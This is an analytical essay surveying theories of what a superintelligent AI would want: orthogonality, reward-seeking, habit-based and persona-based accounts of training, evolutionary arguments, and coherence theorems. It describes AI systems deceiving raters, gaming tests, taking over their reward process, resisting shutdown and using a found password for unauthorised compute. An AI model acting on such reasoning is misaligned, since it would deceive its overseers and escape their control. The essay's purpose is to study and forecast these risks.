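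Loosemore's opponents stressed that programmers must give an AI its goal before it is clever enough to understand what they mean, so they can't rely on its later intelligence to interpret the goal. This part of the older dispute looks different for systems that learn from human writing. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that pre-training plausibly gives today's models human-like concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. Developers can therefore try to shape a model's motives when it already has the relevant concepts. The essay adds that a model can know these concepts without being motivated by them.

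### Could a superintelligence question its own goals?

B001 persists only if the AI does not change it on reflection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that we may assume this about a superintelligence. They reconstruct the usual argument for catastrophe from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities to a much higher degree, and in the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal.

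If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the second, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they wonder how the system would become a threat. A similar objection to Omohundro is that a chess program's calculations don't include being unplugged. Müller and Cannon still accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

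Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal. He discusses Müller and Cannon's example of a superintelligent Go player. The machine can supposedly think that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't just as well think that killing all humans is bad.

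Häggström answers by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is. A clever machine that cares only about winning at Go will see that killing everyone is not bad if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" and the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about that balance.

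Häggström sees one serious way to save Müller and Cannon's argument. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but assigns the combination some probability, and he admits that his own defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable goals like paperclip maximisation are possible. He also warns that even this combination might not keep humans safe. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, the AI might replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

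Even a machine with a completely fixed standard can have reason to change its goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and offers it a deal. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find. The maximiser gives up its goal because accepting the deal will lead to more paperclips.

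Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a more general way to think about this. Reflection might move an AI's goal along a path until further reflection changes nothing. Almost any goal can be such an end point if the orthogonality thesis is right, but there is only one if all three moral claims are true. There might also be several, in which case the end point would depend on the initial goal. To predict what a superintelligence would finally want, one would then need to know both that initial goal and how reflection changes it.

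Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could examine its goals, but they need another premise to show that it would replace a bad goal. In his reply, Häggström is uncertain how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals in ordinary circumstances, and he says the answer may depend on how its designers build it.

### Amodei's version of the objection

By 2026 developers could compare these theories with the behaviour of real AI systems. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, made a similar complaint in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects two positions. The first is that AI systems can't become dangerous on their own because developers will train them to do what people ask. He thinks the many strange behaviours that developers have already seen, including deception and blackmail in tests, rule this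 out. The second is that the training of powerful AI will inevitably lead it to seek power.

According to the second position, as he describes it, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many environments, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model generalises and develops either a desire for power or a habit of reasoning that leads it to seek power for each task. It then treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there too. Omohundro's argument differs in that it starts with an agent that already has a goal and doesn't cover how training produced such an agent.

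Amodei objects that people mistake a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out to be wrong, and researchers have repeatedly failed to foresee how models generalise from training. He thinks one of the argument's most important hidden assumptions is that a model must pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal and choose its actions purely by their consequences. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated than this and pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from pre-training. He reports the view that later training selects among personas, the characters a model has learned to simulate, more than it installs a new goal. Later training can also teach the model *how* to do a task. A coding model, for example, might learn to read the error message, edit the program and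 run the tests, without searching through everything that could make a working program more likely.

If models work this way, the claim that power-seeking is inevitable is false. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less, because they also expect training to produce a tangle of drives and don't assume that an AI will have one narrow goal. Their argument does require those drives to settle into preferences that the AI pursues consistently and that leave no room for humans. Amodei himself says that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks, so a description of 2026 models may not fit a superintelligence.

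Amodei keeps a weaker claim about risk, which is that models develop many unwanted behaviours for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually for humanity as a whole. He says we don't need a specific story about how this would happen. A model might learn from science fiction to expect that AIs rebel. It might conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else, or conclude from an argument about animal welfare that it should kill people. It might also seek power without any further goal, because it has picked up the personality of a fictional mastermind who enjoys power.

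The appeal to many possible routes has a simple mathematical form. If there are *n* independent ways for training to go disastrously wrong and each has probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With twenty routes, the combined probability is about 18% if each has a 1% chance, although no single route is likely, and about 0.2% if each has a 0.01% chance. So the argument can support a serious worry without a detailed model of motivation, but we can't use it to judge how large the risk is until somebody estimates these numbers. The routes are also probably not independent, since one good training method might close several at once.

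Amodei accordingly denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but he calls it a real risk. He does not hold the strict view that nothing follows without a description of the motivation system. Loosemore treats the missing description as a reason to dismiss the warnings, whereas Amodei considers it part of the reason to worry, because developers who don't understand a system's motives can't rule out bad ones. In a footnote, he says the other hidden assumptions should make us less worried about the specific story of power-seeking and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

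Critics on LessWrong replied that Amodei gives up too much. They argue that the principle that power is useful holds in much of the world, including markets, biology and computer security, and that its failure to predict the behaviour of today's models is no evidence against it, because those models are comparatively weak. They add that an AI with no tendency to seek power would not be powerful enough for what people want from it, and that if somebody built one, somebody else could build a stronger AI that had the tendency. This last point is about what competitors will build, so it could be correct even if Amodei is right about any particular system. The comparison with markets is incomplete, because firms that gather resources tend to outlast firms that don't, and a forecaster would have to show that AI training, or competition between AIs, selects for the same trait.

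A defender of Amodei replied that an agent can recognise an incentive without being moved by it. A programming agent might see that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing the software, but keep writing code because training has shaped it to do so. People had to work backwards from the goal to the means to reach the Moon, but experts in established fields mostly act on trained habits. An AI that relied on such habits might understand the argument for seizing power without acting on it. This is a reasonable account of routine programming, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because people would want one partly for unsolved problems, where there are fewer habits to learn and more need to search for new means.

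## The view that motives should be inferred from how the system was trained

Whether an AI acts mostly on habit or searches for new means to its ends depends on its training. Some researchers therefore argue that forecasts about a superintelligence should be based on how it was trained. They reason that training produced whatever motives the system has, so the forecaster should work out what training strengthened.

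*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle: expect an AI to have patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that makes training keep those patterns. The essay compares this with Bayesian updating, in which a person starts with some probabilities and revises them in the light of evidence. A rough version is

P(*m* | training) ∝ P(*m*) · *F(m)*.

Here *m* is a possible motive, *P*(*m*) is how readily the network would pick it up if rewards favoured no particular motive, and *F*(*m*) is how strongly training rewards the behaviour that *m* leads to. If two motives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, *F* is the same for both, and only *P* can favour one over the other. People who reason from training disagree in large part about which motives a network picks up most readily when several would earn the same reward.

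Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it for every test its programs pass. A few of the tests contain mistakes, so the agent sometimes gets more reward by giving a wrong answer. The company later deploys a far more capable version. During a job, this agent finds a password that would give it ten thousand times its assigned computing power. We can't predict from its excellent test scores whether it will use the password, because agents with very different motives could have gotten the same scores.

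### The AI comes to want reward

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, with human ratings as a large part of the reward. She assumes that the company trains the most powerful model it can without pausing, that this kind of training can produce models that do frontier science, and that the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She wants to know what would happen if companies were this careless, and doesn't claim that they will be.

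Cotra expects Alex to understand its own situation very well, like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. The raters will sometimes be wrong, and Alex will then earn more reward by agreeing with them than by correcting them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have earned more by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. So the best strategy for earning reward is to be honest except when deception would earn more, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". More careful raters and more safety tests change which deceptions are rewarded. But complete honesty can at best earn as much as this strategy, and only if the developers have removed every case in which Alex could see that a lie would earn more.

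As long as humans control the rewards, Alex mostly does good work. After deployment, many copies of Alex do research faster than anyone can follow, and the raters have to rely on crude signs of success such as profits. Alex could then get the maximum reward by taking over the process that sets it. Obedience would earn less than the maximum, because training has to leave room to reward better work. Suppose obedience would earn 80% of the maximum over the remaining time and a failed takeover would earn nothing. An attempt then has the higher expected reward once its chance of success passes 80%. Cotra expects that chance to grow as the copies become more capable relative to humans. If the company catches and punishes a premature attempt, she expects Alex to learn to wait for a better chance.

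Cotra also considers it quite plausible that Alex will not care about reward itself, but will have a complicated set of drives that grew out of its training. She still expects a takeover, because Alex could probably satisfy those drives better without humans in control. This part of her forecast relies on Bostrom's convergence argument rather than an account of training, and it holds only if the drives extend far enough into the future and outweigh any scruples about seizing control. Cotra replies that people with normal morals might also rebel if a group with different values had almost complete control over them. Her comparison gives some reason to doubt that ordinary scruples would be enough, but it assumes that Alex would regard human control much as a person would.

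Even a pure reward-seeker would not always want to take over. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an *episode* as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, and argues that the AI's behavior depends heavily on how long it thinks its episode is. If the coding agent received its reward after each job, a takeover would increase its reward only if it succeeded before the job ended. The agent would use the password if the extra computing power helped it pass more tests and it expected no penalty. Once the job was over, it would have no use for the password. If it treated its entire deployment as one episode, it would have time to use the computing power to gain control over its scores.

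Redwood Research also argues that the reasons for expecting an AI to want reward are equally reasons for expecting it to want to be the version that the company keeps using. A coding agent with that motive might leave the password alone, even if using it would raise today's score, because the company might find out and replace it. Redwood calls the wider family that includes both motives "fitness-seeking". It warns that developers who weed out obvious reward-seekers might end up with more cautious fitness-seekers, which are harder to notice.

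An AI could also earn high reward because it has some unrelated long-range goal and plays along until it can pursue that goal freely. Redwood Research suggests this is less likely, because such an AI needs an extra step of reasoning to remember that it wants reward only as a means. If that step never changes what the AI does in training, nothing in training favors keeping it, and it may gradually disappear until the AI simply wants reward. This is a claim about P(*m*), and other researchers answer it with counting arguments about how many long-range goals there are. Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

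### Reward shapes habits

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not generally produce AIs that care mainly about reward. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward.

Turner begins with what reward does during learning. When someone out for pizza with friends enjoys the first bite, reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and makes them more likely in similar situations. If the person wasn't thinking about reward, no thought about reward is strengthened. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin acquires habits about rubbish. It may later discover that a button delivers its reward, but it can also foresee that pressing the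 button would make it care about the button and leave the rubbish lying around, which gives it a reason not to press. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals for much the same reason.

Many people object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. The coin-collecting agent, for instance, would have earned the same score whether it wanted reward, wanted the coin or wanted to reach its usual spot. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he cites human evolution as a counterexample.

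There are also mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these proofs have no bearing on realistic systems, because they assume that the learner effectively tries everything. If people learned this way and an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, everyone would travel there and take it, but in reality people don't acquire a craving for a drug they have never tried.

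Turner's essay covers one family of methods, which adjust a network directly so that it takes rewarded actions more often. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that many other reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, but he doesn't think real training leads toward AIXI. He suspects that whether a system aims at reward depends largely on how much of its computation consists of searching for good actions while it runs. If he is right, a superintelligence that searches a great deal could be closer to Cotra's forecast than today's models are.

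Language models have weakened one of Turner's arguments. In 2022 he asked why an AI at the start of its training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In a follow-up essay, he concedes that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. They may also have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue it, and reinforcement learning could strengthen such thoughts. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one. Refuting this prediction would require a published result in which an ordinarily trained system chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

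Current models often find unintended ways to score well, for instance by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. Turner doesn't count this as evidence against his view, because a model can take a shortcut to passing the tests without caring about the reward it gets for passing them. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This somewhat supports his view, but, as he says, nobody has a reliable test of why a model acted as it did.

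Whether Cotra or Turner is closer to the truth may depend on how varied the training is. If it covers 1,000 equally common kinds of task, a habit that is useful for only one of them can be reinforced in only one episode out of a thousand. The thought "what will the graders reward here?" is useful in all of them. Turner acknowledges that broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward in this way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that narrow habits fail in unfamiliar situations, so training shifts influence toward more general motives. But developers may calculate reward in only a handful of ways, in which case a separate motive for each could be enough to do well in training.

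Applying Turner's account to the coding agent means asking what training strengthened in similar situations. If the agent often passed tests by looking for extra machines when its programs ran slowly, it may use the password to look for them. If it never did this, it may treat the password like any other text in the files. But Turner's account doesn't rule out that the agent would seek power. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control over its reward button so that nobody could use the button to change its values. A very capable agent that had come to value working software might want more computing power for similarly practical reasons.

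### The AI plays a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model* how they and others at Anthropic think about the company's models. In pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting human writing well requires it. Suppose that in a story Linda asks David for a job reference, and David secretly wants the job himself. To continue the story, the model needs to represent what each of them wants. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly talk to. A forecaster can predict much of what the AI will do from the Assistant's traits, as a reader might with a character in a novel.

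The account also predicts what training will do to the character. When developers train the model to answer a request *x* with *y*, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say *y* in reply to *x*, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the strictest version of this idea, training works like Bayes' rule applied to possible characters *c*:

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) · P(*y* | *x*, *c*).

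This would explain a surprising result called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when given simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the characters the Assistant might be are malicious. A malicious character puts a security hole in ordinary code half the time, and any other character does so 1% of the time. One example of insecure code raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. A malicious character would also say malicious things on other subjects.

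Now suppose that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Nearly every character would provide it, so the example is almost no evidence of malice, and the probability stays near 1%. As this predicts, when researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

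Researchers have also looked for the characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind, and they could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour by adjusting it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. This is better evidence for the persona account than behaviour alone, because it suggests that training drew on an existing character rather than creating new motives. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may also be the easiest for researchers to interpret, so the evidence may be somewhat biased in that account's favour.

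They expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives that no human could understand. An AI may also pick up its character from stories about AIs. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Fiction contains few AI characters who are comfortable with being switched off, so Marks and colleagues suggest writing some into the training data. If they are right, whether a superintelligence resists shutdown could depend partly on which characters its training data included.

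For the coding agent, we would ask what kind of programmer would act as it did in training. If the agent earned its rewards through honest work, the character is probably a conscientious engineer who would report the password to the company. But some of the tests were wrong, and the agent earned more reward by satisfying them anyway. If it did so knowingly and without permission, the character may be a programmer who cheats when nobody objects. That programmer is more likely to use the password, and perhaps to behave badly outside programming too.

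Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant is the only source of *agency* in the system, by which they roughly mean having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. At one extreme of the possibilities they describe, the underlying network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so. At the other, the network is like a simulation engine that has no preferences, and only the simulated character has agency.

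In between, the network might choose among characters in a way that serves an aim none of them has. Suppose that developers train a model to answer questions but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. It could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about those games. The system as a whole would then mislead people. A forecaster who had studied only the characters would miss this, because Alice never answers the question and Bob sincerely doesn't know.

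An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. They wrote a message in which a user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and one it dislikes if the coin lands tails. They had the model continue the message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same network was usually close to even across many versions of this test. Marks and colleagues think this counts against the idea that a finished model merely predicts text. The result could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

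### Where the three forecasts part

Under each of these accounts, what the agent does about the password depends on the circumstances. The table shows what each account suggests in three cases.

| Situation | The agent wants reward | The agent has many habits | The agent plays a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company permits the extra computing power, and it helps to pass tests | Uses it | Uses it if the situation is familiar enough | Uses it |
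| The company forbids it but probably won't notice during the job | Uses it if this raises the score | Depends on whether training rewarded similar workarounds | A conscientious engineer refuses, and a cheat may use it |
| The job is over and no reward is at stake | Has no use for it, unless it sees the whole deployment as one episode | Probably ignores it, unless it has come to value something beyond the job | An engineer leaves it alone, and an ambitious character may keep it |

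The accounts agree most when the company approves and the job requires more power, which is when a forecast matters least. They also agree, for different reasons, that rewarding the agent for exploiting broken tests makes trouble more likely. Exploiting the tests may make the agent think about its score, strengthen a habit of taking shortcuts, or suggest that it is a dishonest character.

The reward-seeking and persona accounts lead to different forecasts for when nobody is watching and when the job is over, and these cases resemble the ones that matter for a superintelligence. The accounts also imply different remedies. Inoculation prompting, which rewrites the requests so that they permit the exploit, could prevent most of the damage if the agent plays a character, but it doesn't remove a reward-seeking agent's incentive to seek a higher score. Its success therefore favours the persona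 account, at least for the models that researchers have tried it on. Redwood Research adds that the technique may also help models with good motives earn nearly as much reward as models with any other motives, so an advocate of the reward-seeking account can welcome it too.

### Domestication and natural selection

Other writers compare AI development with biological evolution. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends an argument he developed with Simon Friederich that AI systems are domesticated. Natural selection has given wild animals, which compete to survive and reproduce, a deep drive toward self-preservation. AI developers instead keep the systems that do what people want, much as breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Boudry thinks people who worry about AI domination confuse the fixed drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, temporary targets of software.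 He sees no reason to expect that intelligence alone would give a superintelligence the drives of an evolved creature.

Boudry is answering three biologists and AI researchers who warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", including systems that copy themselves and evolve beyond human control. They point out that as systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour because nobody will understand how they work inside. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. But he accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild could evolve a drive to survive after millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing them. The dispute is mainly about whether dangerous motives could also arise in systems whose developers still decide which versions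 survive.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a language model has acquired preferences but no inherent values. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so evolution has equipped organisms with internal signals that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen traces values back to such signals. A language model doesn't have to find its own electricity, and developers select it for being useful to others. He worries more about servile systems that tell people what they want to hear than about domineering ones.

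These evolutionary arguments give a good reason not to expect an AI to want survival or dominance for its own sake. But an AI could still seek power as a means to another goal, just as Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown only to win games. Heylighen separately rejects this instrumental power-seeking, arguing that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function because there are too many possible outcomes to evaluate. That is a serious objection to a perfect maximiser, but it may not apply to an agent with a rough plan, which can see that a password would speed up a job without calculating the value of every possible future.

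The comparison with dogs also leaves out a possibility that Cotra considers important. A sufficiently capable AI, unlike a dog, might work out what its trainers hope to see and behave that way only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Selection for usefulness would then favour AIs that look useful to the people who judge them. Boudry denies that a deployed language model can really deceive, because its future doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. During training, however, a pattern of thought's survival can depend on whether it deceives a rater, if doing so earns a higher score. A false report that hides a stolen password also does the same damage whether or not we call it deception.

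One reader of Boudry's essay replied by citing a 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident suggests that a system can do serious unauthorised things in pursuit of a task without drives evolved through competition for food, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive.

### Forecasts about training that nobody has done yet

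All these accounts are based on how developers train AI now, or did a few years ago, and a superintelligence may be trained differently. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the persona account fits current models: post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the model already has, and reusing a familiar character is an easy way to earn the rewards. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. Chess and Go programs became superhuman through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate and no human-like character to build on. Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't find that their account predicted behaviour any worse. But they think it might become less accurate if future AIs learn to run hundreds of factories at once or to work directly with data that no human can sense.

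Learning may also continue after deployment. In a discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one commenter asked how this would affect the behavioral selection model. The reply was that the forecaster must then say which moment the forecast is about, because the most influential motives may change over time. The coding agent might start out with honest habits and lose them over a year in which customers reward it for speed.

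A forecaster therefore needs to know how motives change as systems become more capable, as well as where they came from. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect AIs to develop goals of increasingly wide scope, and give the example of humans, who evolved to seek the approval of their neighbours and now sometimes seek worldwide fame. The Violet Hour, reviewing their paper in *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, finds this suggestive but notes that it is only one example. An AI that runs a company might plan years ahead for that company and never want anything larger, and we would need a theory of why its goals would grow to predict that they will.

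The difficulty is greater if AI systems design their successors, as Cotra expects Alex's copies to do. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on the motive the forecaster identified, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 60%. The real figure could be much higher or lower because it depends on what the AI designers want, and the accounts disagree about that too. An agent that wants a high score for its present job has a reason to build a successor that impresses the graders, whatever that successor would want. A conscientious agent would try to build what the company asked for. An agent with a stable long-range goal would try to give its successors the same goal, which would make their motives easier to predict many generations ahead than if the original agent were driven by habits.

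## Whether a highly capable system must have coherent goals

An agent can protect a long-range goal, or pass it on to its successors, only if the goal stays roughly the same from one situation to the next. Omohundro's and Bostrom's forecasts depend on this consistency. Many writers on AI risk think we may assume it in a superintelligence. Their reasoning, called the *coherence argument*, is that an agent with conflicting preferences will sometimes throw away things it values, that a superintelligence would not do this, and that it will therefore act like an expected-utility maximiser.

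### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It has A again and is $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will make the same trades again, and after 1,000 rounds it has lost $3,000. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

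Such preferences can have ordinary causes. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the cup with less sugar in each pair. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can escape the simple pump. It can see that if it accepted the second swap, it would also accept the third and end up with A and $3 less. It would rather have C and $1 less, so it buys C and refuses the second swap.

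Gustafsson describes a different series of offers that also exploits this agent. The seller first offers to let the agent keep A for $1 and end the bargaining. If the agent refuses, the seller offers B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, the seller offers C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, and it prefers B. Refusing to pay the $1 then means ending up with B, and it prefers A to B even at a cost of $1. So it pays the $1, though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. In an extended version, the agent pays more than a million dollars.

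Foresight therefore doesn't make circular preferences safe. But an agent without circular preferences is not necessarily an expected-utility maximiser.

### What the theorem adds

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, or *axioms*.

| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that violates it |
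|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Can't rank a career in law against one in music, even if the law firm adds $1 to its offer |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | Prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a 50% chance of coffee to a 50% chance of tea |
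| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Would not accept any risk of killing someone, however small, for a slightly better result |

The theorem lets us predict an agent's new choices from its old ones. Suppose a finished project is worth 1 to an agent and an abandoned one 0. If the agent is indifferent between a half-finished project and a 40% chance of a finished one, the half-finished project is worth 0.4. We can then predict that the agent won't give it up for a 30% chance of a finished one.

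The theorem derives expected utility from axioms, so a money-pump argument for expected utility must show that violating each axiom leads to a loss. Gustafsson thinks he can show this for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. This gap matters for AI because a system with an absolute prohibition, like the agent in the last row, violates continuity, and that prohibition might be what stops it from seizing power.

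### Agents that can't rank everything

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the coherence argument fails at completeness. He gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and we can't represent it as maximising expected utility.

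An agent with a gap could lose money through trades that its preferences allow but don't require. If it has the egg, it might swap it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either. It would end up with the egg and one dollar less. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He proves that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards from them.

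Thornley also examines other results cited as coherence theorems. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can be led into sure losses if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they place no constraint on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which ignored completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as a full ranking. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may avoid those too.

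A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems plainly exist and concern a kind of coherence, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't foolish. Gustafsson argues that plans for avoiding money pumps turn out to have problems once the plans are spelled out. For most of his book, he assumes that only the options still open to an agent affect which choice is rational, whereas Thornley's agent also considers the options it turned down. That difference may be a good objection to Thornley's policy in a theory of rationality, but a forecaster needs to know what machines will do, and a machine could follow the policy with little more than a record of past offers.

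Still, Thornley's result doesn't imply that an AI with gaps would be harmless. An agent that can't decide between the egg and the album still prefers $2 to $1, and it may want computing power and security to pursue whichever it ends up choosing. A gap would help only if it fell between the right outcomes. If an AI had a gap between outcomes in which its operators shut it down and outcomes in which they didn't, it might not be willing to give up anything to prevent shutdown. Its designers would have to find a way to train that gap into it.

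The philosopher Adam Bales also concludes in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) that the argument from exploitation to expected-utility maximisation fails. The argument is doubtful in practice too, because a money pump works only if somebody makes the agent the right offers in the right order, and the agent may do better to accept an occasional small loss than to reorganise all its preferences.

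### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, which applies even if a superintelligence satisfies every axiom. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for an agent caught in a money pump, if we assign the highest value to the history in which it pays $3 a round. So knowing that a system maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour, and we can't derive resistance to shutdown from it.

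To make a prediction, the forecaster has to restrict what the utility function can be about. If the agent cares about how much money it ends up with, the trick no longer works, and losing the $3 leaves it worse off. Gustafsson faces a related problem with an agent that might value "A when I could have kept A for free" differently from A itself. An agent that distinguishes outcomes this finely can avoid exploitation despite its circular preferences, unless there are limits on which differences may count.

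A defender of the coherence argument can reasonably say that nobody is worried about twitching robots. People will build superintelligences to cure diseases and run companies, so these systems' goals will probably concern lasting results in the world. That forecast depends on assumptions about what people will build and how they'll train it. Those assumptions are already a partial model of motivation, and they don't come from the theorem.

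### The argument from useful work

Many defenders don't rely on the theorems. They expect coherent goals because people will pay for systems that can complete long, difficult projects. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, which people built by giving ChatGPT internet access and other abilities so that it could pursue objectives.

Training on long tasks might favour goal pursuit even if nobody intends it. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the project and the system can't correct mistakes, it completes a 100-step project about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step project about 0.004%. To complete 1,000 steps reliably, a system must either make far fewer mistakes or notice them and get back on course, which is the kind of steering that Yudkowsky and Soares call wanting.

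I think this argument is better than the one from money pumps, but its conclusion is narrower, because it gives a reason to expect consistency only for the length of a project. How consistent the system is beyond that depends on what training rewarded and what the system remembers.

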